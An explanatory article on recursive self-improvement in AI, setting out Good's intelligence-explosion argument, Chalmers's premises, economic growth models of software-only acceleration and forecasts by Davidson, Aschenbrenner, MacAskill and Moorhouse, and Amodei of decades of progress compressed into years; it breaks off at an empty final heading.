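# Recursive self-improvement in AI and whether it could compress decades of social change into years

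## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more to the design of the next ones. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century and was speculative for most of its history. AI systems now write much of the code that companies use to build newer systems, and they do some of the research. Some researchers expect this process to take AI far beyond human ability within a few years and to compress decades of social change into the same period. Others expect the process to slow down, or expect society to adopt its products as slowly as it usually adopts new technology.

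### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its best-known form. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
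4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He had already presented the core of this idea in an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). There he imagined a machine good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, to start designing a better one, and he expected an "explosion" at that point.

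The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. A machine that designs a better machine has made one improvement, but an explosion requires many in succession. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has worked through the mathematics of this process, notes that Good left the repetition implicit. Good also left out the premise that each better machine finds the next improvement at least as easily as its predecessor found the last.

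The pace of improvement depends heavily on that premise, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that the first machine needs 12 months to design its successor, and that every machine works twice as fast as the one before. If each improvement takes the same amount of work, the second machine needs 6 months, the third needs 3, and the endless series fits inside two years. If each improvement takes twice the work of the last, every machine needs 12 months, and progress is fast but steady. If each takes three times the work of the last, the intervals stretch to 18 months, then 27, then more than 40. In this last case there is no explosion, even though the machines keep getting better without limit and every one of them is cleverer than any person.

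Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it has none. Even without a ceiling, progress could slow to a crawl if further improvements become harder to make. One of Good's fellow editors on the volume made a similar point in a bracketed note at the end of the chapter, saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make headway. Economists now make a version of this objection. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something it needs.

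### How AI systems get better

One input the loop might run short of is the computation used to train models. A present-day AI model is a very long list of numbers. In training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

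Besides using more compute, researchers can improve algorithms by changing a model's internal layout or the rule for adjusting its numbers, so that training reaches the same result with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. Progress also depends on data, which includes the text from which a model first learns and the practice tasks on which it later gets rewards for good answers. The line between data and algorithms is blurry, and some researchers think that most apparent improvements in algorithms actually come from better data.

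Researchers need experiments to find better recipes. They usually test an idea about training by using it to train a model, often a small one. The computing power used in these trials, called experimental compute, is a large share of the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of models.

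AI systems can serve as research staff in this process. A finished model can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and propose another, for the price of the chips it runs on. If it finds a better recipe, the next model is more capable and does the same work better. This loop adds chips only indirectly and more slowly, when better AI earns or attracts the money to buy them.

Chips and algorithms both raise capability, so researchers often combine them into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model on four times as many chips, with algorithms three times as efficient, it has twelve times the effective compute, meaning it would have needed twelve times as many chips to get the same result with its old algorithms. This calculation assumes that an algorithmic gain helps equally at every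 scale. However, Cunningham and colleagues draw on work by Hans Gundlach and other researchers, who found that the gains so far have been larger for very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing more until the stock of chips grew, and a loop that improved only algorithms would stop.

Capability is harder to measure than its inputs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an internal version called AECI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. If algorithmic gains count for as much as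 chips, the twelvefold increase in the example is worth about 16 points, roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

The other common measure is the task time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Both measures have known flaws, and both combine into one number abilities that may grow at very different speeds.

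### Four terms that people confuse

A good deal of the disagreement over RSI comes from the use of one name for several things. Cunningham and colleagues, who found the term too inconsistent to build on, define four others. In slightly adapted form they are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today goes back into it as an input tomorrow |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can do every task in AI research at least as well as human researchers and at no greater cost |
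| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power |
| Intelligence explosion | Self-sustaining acceleration carries AI far past human ability in a short time; in the strict sense of some economic models, capability goes to infinity in finite time |

Feedback loops are common in technology. Engineers use computers to design computer chips, and most technologies help produce their own next version in a similar way. AI has had such loops for a long time.

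Full automation means that AI can do all the research, but a company might still employ human researchers after that point because of regulation or slowness to change. Full automation also doesn't guarantee acceleration. The machines in the example above that took 12, 18 and 27 months did all the research themselves, and they slowed down. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, while people still do part of the work, if AI's help grows fast enough.

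Self-sustaining acceleration has an exact test. Hold the number of researchers and chips fixed, raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%, and see how much faster new improvements arrive. If they arrive more than 1% faster, the growth rate itself rises as algorithms get better. If they arrive less than 1% faster, each year's gains are a smaller fraction of what is already there, and growth fades. Economists call a response of this sort, so many percent for one percent, an elasticity. Here it is the sum of two effects, and the condition is

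a + b × c > 1

where a is the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, b is the percentage gain in AI capability from 1% better algorithms, and c is the percentage gain in the rate of improvement from 1% more capability. The product b × c is the loop through AI. Take a = 0.4, b = 2 and c = 0.2, again as invented values. The total is 0.8. Every link in the loop works, AI is a real help to the researchers, and progress still slows unless someone adds people or chips. Raise c to 0.4 and the total becomes 1.2, which is enough. Much of the dispute over RSI turns on a closely related number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

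A total above 1 can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity. AI may improve it very quickly, but the software can at most double its use of the chip. Progress then comes in a spurt that ends when the easy gains run out.

In the strict sense, an intelligence explosion requires capability to reach infinity by a finite date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if each cycle of improvement takes a fixed time, however large the gain per cycle. The time per cycle has to shrink towards zero, as it did in the series of 12, 6 and 3 months. Growth can therefore stay faster than exponential indefinitely without being an explosion in this sense. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The models are meant to describe growth over some period before a physical or practical limit takes over.

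### From Good to the AI companies

Good wrote of an explosion, and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Its origin is unclear, but Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with popularizing it and perhaps coining it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, listed "recursive self-enhancement" beside faster hardware among the reasons why AI might pass the human level very quickly. Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008, titled "Recursive Self-Improvement", went further. According to a summary from the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky held that a process capable of improving other processes should, when it works on itself, either flatline or "foom" (run away), and that anything resembling human-paced progress is extremely unlikely. The test above lends this some support, because steady growth on fixed resources requires a total of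 exactly 1. But growth can look steady for years if the total is slightly above or below 1.

By 2026 the phrase was common in company announcements and had grown vaguer. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some leading AI companies apply it whenever AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. The computer scientist John Thickstun told reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which meets the looser definition. No AI had met the stricter one by the summer of 2026, and *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) quotes Anthropic to that effect. Jeff Clune, whose start-up Recursive Superintelligence is trying to build such a system, put the chance of one at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam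 Altman, meanwhile told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as reported in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. "Singularity" is an older and even looser term for the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development.

Ord's usage is the most practical. It covers everything from systems in which people do almost all the work to systems in which AI does all of it, including loops whose gains soon run out. RSI is already under way in this sense, so the important questions are how strong the loop is and whether it is getting stronger.

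### Two questions

In the conclusions of his 1965 paper, Good predicted an intelligence explosion and, in the next sentence, that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". The second prediction does not follow from the first without a further premise.

The loop that could accelerate AI research needs only the abilities that help to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad ones that raise output in the wider economy. The distinction has some basis in how training works, since AI improves most readily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming, mathematics and tuning its own algorithms while improving slowly at work that is harder to grade, although a breakthrough in the narrow capabilities might also improve the broad ones.

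Whether society changes at the same speed also depends on what people do with the systems. Axios points out that companies have to redesign how they work, governments have to build expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust a tool that keeps changing. AI research could advance very quickly for a year with little effect outside the laboratories. Ten years of putting existing systems to use could also change society a great deal, even if AI research didn't accelerate at all.

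## The case that AI research could sustain its own acceleration

People who expect an intelligence explosion have tried to support the premise that Good left out, that improvements stay easy enough to find, first with philosophical arguments and later with growth models from economics. Their case now requires AI that can do AI research, rather than every intellectual activity, and it requires no chips beyond those a company already owns.

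### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into steps so that a critic would have to say which one fails. Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

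1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters could include a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

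One argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method used to create the first AI is what Chalmers calls "extendible", meaning that its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has a similar limit, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

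The third premise is the explosion itself. If a system is more intelligent than its creator by a certain amount and is also a better designer, it can create a system that surpasses it by at least as much, and so on up to AI++. This works only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and lists ways it might fail. Intelligence might have a maximum level, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish. If a 10% gain in one generation led to 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

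The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough steps to reach superintelligence. It can apply to any ability, not just general intelligence, as long as having more of that ability makes a system proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Chalmers suggests programming as an example. Other abilities would then improve only as far as they correlate with programming ability, and Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

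None of this gives a timetable. Chalmers argues for "soon" rather than "eventually" by adding that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. That is a reason to expect quick steps, but it doesn't show that each step will be quicker than the last.

### Feeding the rate of improvement

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, had already asked what kind of loop would make the steps quicker. In his example, a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the interest. He believes he has discovered compound interest because his earnings have increased his earning power, but his cumulative earnings still grow linearly, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. If he instead owned $100,000 of bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would compound at 4% a year.

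One way to tell the two cases apart is to give the man a $10,000 windfall and see whether his future earnings rise faster. Yudkowsky applied this test to computer chips, in reply to people who said that chip design was already recursive because engineers use computers. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, chip performance would double every 19 months instead of the usual 18, and that if they had sealed computers from ten years in the future, it would double every 17. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link more of the old machines together, but neither he nor the commenter had figures from Intel.

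Now suppose the engineers are programs running on the chips they design. Chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. Each doubling would then take half as long as the one before, as in the earlier series of 12, 6 and 3 months. Yudkowsky didn't offer this as a forecast. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the scenario left out things that even the simplest growth models include, and that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without any acceleration.

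Yudkowsky's distinction is useful for judging reports of AI's help with research, although Hanson's objection is fair and researchers try to address it in the later models. A coding assistant that makes every engineer 20% faster but never improves is like the single bond. If AI systems make up the research staff, every improvement in the algorithms makes the staff larger or faster, which is like reinvesting the interest.

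### A research staff on existing chips

The AI staff could be very large because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. The number of copies rises as models grow. If a company has 100 times as much training compute, it usually makes the model about 10 times larger and trains it on about 10 times as much data. Each copy then needs 10 times as much computing power, so the company can run 10 times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

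The best-known calculation of this kind came a year earlier from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected companies to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute and calculated that those chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. These AI researchers might soon work at 10 or even 100 times human speed. By comparison, a leading AI company at the time had a few hundred researchers.

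Aschenbrenner did not conclude that research would go a million times faster, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. The forecast was a tenfold speed-up. Algorithms had been improving about threefold a year, or about 100,000-fold in a decade, and a tenfold speed-up would fit that decade into a year. The result would be a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from systems already as good as expert researchers. The schedule for getting there was:

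| Period | Stage | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | AI does much of the engineering but has blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027–28 | AI does more than 90% of the research | More than 3 times |
| 2028–29 | AI does all of it | More than 10 times |

The weak point is the step from the number of researchers to the speed of research. The figure of 100 million researchers is calculated from chips and prices, but the tenfold speed-up rests on Aschenbrenner's judgement that so many researchers would surely find a way to use the same chips ten times as well, by avoiding bugs, choosing experiments more carefully and predicting results without running them.

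Eth and Davidson also caution that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The computation needed would fall as algorithms improved. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has doubled every six months in recent years. At that pace, a thousandfold reduction would take five years, or less if AI had already sped up the research. They guess that full automation might cut the doubling time from six months to one or two.

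### The threshold

A large staff gives progress a push. Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and Eth and Davidson reduce this to a single number, the returns to research (r). The standard model comes from the economics of growth. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the research effort going into it. Leaving out a constant, the speed at which A rises is

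dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^a

The letters a and b do not have the meanings they had in the test for self-sustaining acceleration given earlier. Here a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The other letter, b, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

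growth rate of A = R^a / A^b

With a fixed staff, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. To keep that rate steady, R^a must grow in proportion to A^b, so A doubles a/b times for each doubling of R. Under steady growth, total past effort doubles as often as current effort, so A also doubles a/b times for each doubling of total past effort. This makes a/b equal to the returns to research, r.

After full automation, the staff is software. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives

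growth rate of A = A^(a−b)

If a is larger than b, r is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If a is smaller than b, r is below 1 and growth slows. If they are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential at a steady rate. This restates the earlier test for self-sustaining acceleration.

The same formula shows how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. With a = 1, this is 2^(1/r − 1). At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.7 it takes about 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, which is the figure Eth and Davidson use for illustration, the totals are:

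| Returns to research (r) | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 months | 4.4 years | 90 years |
| 1.0 | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

In the model, every later doubling at r = 1.2 happens before the end of the tenth month, however many there are. At r = 0.7, a millionfold improvement takes most of a century. But the difference is small at first. Even at r = 0.7, efficiency rises about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson estimate that this very roughly matches the yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems in 2025, which included the effect of more and better chips. A year of research at r = 0.7 could still be dangerous, because this growth would start from AI that can already do all of AI research.

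Lowering a from 1 to 0.3 leaves the threshold at r = 1, but progress then departs from a steady exponential much more slowly on either side of it. With a at 0.3, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last if r is 1.2, and 1.09 times as long if r is 0.7.

Ord points out that if A is only efficiency, a model like this describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, with more researchers but no more capable ones. Ord regards it as a lower bound because a company could also use better algorithms to make each researcher more capable. Eth and Davidson count gains in capability by asking how many extra copies of the old system would have been equally useful. That makes the model more complete but A harder to measure, because nobody can reliably say how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

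There is a ceiling on what a fixed set of chips can do, and at that ceiling more research achieves nothing, so r is zero. An explosion that starts with r above 1 therefore speeds up only until r falls to 1, and then slows down. If r falls by the same amount with each doubling, an explosion that starts at r = 1.2 begins to slow a sixth of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings, while one that starts at r = 3 gets two-thirds of the way before slowing. A higher ceiling leaves more room for improvement and makes r fall more slowly.

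Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-only explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming chips are held fixed and no one stops the process. Their estimate rests on a guess that r is between about 0.5 and 2, a range that spans the threshold.

### How much progress in a year

An explosion might be short or slow, so knowing that r is above 1 doesn't settle how much would change. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates AI progress after full automation, with chips held fixed. The simulation assumes that software had recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. It divides those three months by an initial speed-up to get the first doubling time. After each doubling, it uses the formula above to calculate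 how long the next one takes, and lowers r a little so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden ran this many times with randomly chosen values for four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Benefit of extra researchers working in parallel (a) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
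| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how many times faster this would make AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 and averaged 5, which corresponds to about 10 for software alone. A simple growth model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 for the initial software speed-up, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easiest improvements by then.

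The results are measured in years of total AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to chips, so achieving three years of total progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. For scale, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
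|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%, and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. They think thirty years of progress in one year is out of reach unless AI finds a radically new way to make progress.

Most of the 60% comes from the initial jump in speed, so it is not the chance of a runaway loop. If software progress became six times faster and stayed at that speed, three years of total progress would fit into one year. The simulation gives each doubling of the initial speed-up equal weight, which puts about 60% of the range above six. The jump alone would therefore produce nearly the same estimate. The loop adds to the jump in some runs and progress slows after it in others, but these effects roughly cancel out in this estimate. With every input at its median,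 the loop is weak. Even if r stayed at 1.2, software would have to double twenty times before the pace of progress doubled once.

The loop matters more for the faster outcomes. At constant speed, fitting three years of progress into four months would take an 18-fold jump. Only about 21% of the range is that high, but 41% of the simulation's runs reach that outcome. Fitting ten years into four months would take a 60-fold jump, which is outside the range, yet 12% of the runs achieve that much progress. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 should therefore lower the 41% and 12% estimates a good deal and the 60% estimate much less, while someone who doubts the eightfold jump should lower all three.

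Two variants of the simulation give a similar chance of three years' progress in one year. In the first, training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, and the estimates hardly change. In the second, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think it rises because the second variant uses higher values for r and the ceiling.

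### What has to be true

The derivation treats research effort as proportional to algorithmic efficiency, which holds only if AI does all the research. Partial automation can still help a great deal. Eth and Davidson note that if AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could spend all their time on the other 5%, which would then get 20 times as much human attention. But this is a one-time gain, or a single bond in Yudkowsky's sense. Unless AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks, the people doing them will limit the pace of research. Managers' decisions also affect the pace, so Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses the work to understand a new system, check its safety or assess legal risks.

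A second assumption is that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In the simulation, experimental compute stays fixed while the number of automated researchers grows enormously. Each 1% increase in their thinking raises total research input by a fixed percentage, no matter how scarce experiments are. Aschenbrenner regarded limited computing power as the most important obstacle, and much of the dispute over a software-only explosion is about whether this assumption is reasonable.

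Training takes time as well, often months for a leading model. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. A 30-fold gain could make the run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long. Ord expects each round of improvement to still take some minimum time. Progress might then speed up for a while, settle into steady exponential growth much faster than today's, and later level off at the ceiling.

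The height of that ceiling is the most uncertain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the human brain uses about 10^24 operations for learning by adulthood. They suppose that the first AI able to do all of AI research will take about 10^28 operations to train, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They argue that the brain is far from the limit. It has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, which is very little by the standards of language models. People also spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to AI research. After allowing for a wide margin of error, Davidson and Houlden put the total room for improvement at between a millionfold and 10^16-fold.

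They say that a fair amount of this is guesswork, and the range is far beyond anything researchers have measured. The training compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is small by comparison. However, the lower headline estimate, three years of progress at the recent pace, requires only a thousandfold improvement, not much more than the gain already measured for GPT-2. The higher estimate, ten years of progress, requires a ten-billionfold improvement, far larger than any in the history of AI algorithms.

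## The case that a century of change could fit in a decade

Faster AI research would change little outside the AI companies unless AI also sped up work in fields such as medicine, energy and manufacturing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it would. They think that once AI matches the world's human researchers, a century of technological progress in under ten years is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow AI down. They count new ideas of every kind as progress, from jet aircraft to game theory. The decade would begin soon after AI reaches that level, whenever that is.

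### How fast research effort would grow

The world has about ten million researchers, and their total effort grows by about 4% a year. Research effort by AI, which MacAskill and Moorhouse measure by the number of human researchers who would do the same work, could grow much faster. The cost of running a model of a given ability had been falling about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available to run models was also growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would allow AI research effort to grow 25-fold each year (10 × 2.5).

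MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort would grow 600 times faster than human research effort, because 2,400% a year is 600 times 4%. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. Human research effort doubles in about 18 years and AI effort would double in under three months, which is about 80 times as fast. The estimate of 25-fold yearly growth may also be too high. A rule in a footnote in the paper implies that a tenfold gain in training makes a model only about three times cheaper to run, which would reduce the yearly growth to about eightfold.

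While AI does only a small share of research, its growth barely affects the total. That changes at parity, when AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined. If each side then counts as 1 and AI effort grows fivefold in the next year, the total goes from 2 to about 6. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades, and they give two scenarios for the ten years after it:

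| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 1,000-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort (the product) | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Only the aggressive scenario includes a self-sustaining software loop. The conservative scenario is less cautious than it looks, because it assumes that algorithms still improve 2.5-fold every year while training compute stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in compute.

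### From research effort to a century of progress

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same growth formula as the models of a software explosion:

growth rate of A = R^a / A^b

Here A is the technology of the whole economy, measured by productivity, and R is total research effort. The values a = 0.75 and b = 2.4 come from a study of American research since 1930. The returns to research, a/b, are about 0.31, far below the threshold of 1, so technology in general can't sustain its own acceleration. In this argument it doesn't have to, because growth in AI supplies the extra research effort.

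With research effort growing 4% a year, productivity grows 0.31 × 4%, or about 1.25% a year. A century at that rate multiplies productivity by about 3.5. Fitting the same gain into ten years takes a growth rate ten times as high, and the effort needed is:

1. To raise the growth rate tenfold, R^0.75 must rise tenfold, so R must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep it there while ideas get harder to find, R must then grow 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is 1.4^10, or about 29.
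3. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620.

Effort cannot jump 21.5-fold on the first day, so MacAskill and Moorhouse set a somewhat higher requirement of about one doubling a year, or a thousandfold increase in ten years. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, which they estimate would bring more than 300 years of progress.

Research also takes laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments, which the calculation so far leaves out. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, roughly their shares of research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow, the required increase in thinking rises from 620-fold to about 7,000-fold, which they round up to 10,000. They compare this with a "ten billion-fold" increase in the conservative scenario, but their table gives ten million, which reduces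 the margin from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand.

Solving the formula directly gives slightly lower results than theirs and shows how much depends on each assumption:

| Growth in AI research effort over ten years | Years of progress if only thinking counts | Years of progress with physical inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (more chips, no better algorithms) | 80 | 50 |
| 10 million-fold (conservative) | 280 | 170 |
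| 100 trillion-fold (aggressive) | 660 | 430 |

The software loop therefore matters less to this argument than it does inside the AI companies. Without it, the conservative scenario still produces more than a century of change in a decade. But if algorithms also stopped improving, the total would be about half a century of change.

The table assumes that 1% more thinking always adds 0.7% to research effort, however scarce laboratories become. The economist Phil Trammell suggested to MacAskill and Moorhouse that a growing AI workforce would first do the work that many researchers can do at once, and eventually have little left to do but wait for experiments. In a formula that captures this, progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises yearly productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, about 13 times the normal rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse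 concede that this is close enough to the tenfold rate their case needs that the case "no longer seems clear", especially because the formula leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The case is weaker still over the whole decade, because effort reaches that level only at the end, so growth averages about seven times the normal rate, or 70 years of progress in ten.

The paper gives three replies. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could make up for slower progress elsewhere. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. They could also learn several sciences in more depth than any person has time for. The first reply is the weakest. As a footnote acknowledges, a field that advances quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, so rapid progress there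 may add little to overall productivity. Most people also wouldn't count a century's worth of mathematics, with no new medicines, as a century of change.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar prediction for biology and medicine, where experiments are slow. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in these fields into 5 to 10 years, and calls this the "compressed 21st century".

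The starting point is "powerful AI", which Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, again defines as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Amodei imagines millions of copies of such a system and asks how much each further increase in intelligence would achieve. Economists ask the same about labour or land when they study marginal returns, meaning what one more unit adds when everything else stays fixed. Amodei lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence:

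- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **People.** Laws, safety trials and reluctance to change all slow things down.
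- **Physical laws.** Some things are impossible.

Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and loosen later, as AI finds ways around some of them. For example, AI might design a test on cells in a dish to replace a slower one on live animals.

Biology is a good test of the idea because it faces most of these limits. Amodei is optimistic because he thinks that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, have driven much of the field's progress, and that small groups often made them through skill rather than large budgets. If a shortage of talent limits such discoveries, more talent should bring more of them. In passages collected by the website AI for Less Suffering, Amodei expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that does everything a biologist does, including directing experiments, and to make these discoveries at least ten times as often. Amodei trained in biophysics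 and his judgement is informed, but the essay doesn't test it by counting past discoveries and identifying what delayed each one.

Amodei's forecast does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He writes in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than readers might imagine because of the same diminishing returns. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stay only slightly above the best humans for the following five to ten years. If AI went much further, change might come faster than he forecasts. But far greater intelligence would not make mice age faster, so the objection is stronger for theory than for drug trials.

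### Robots that build robots

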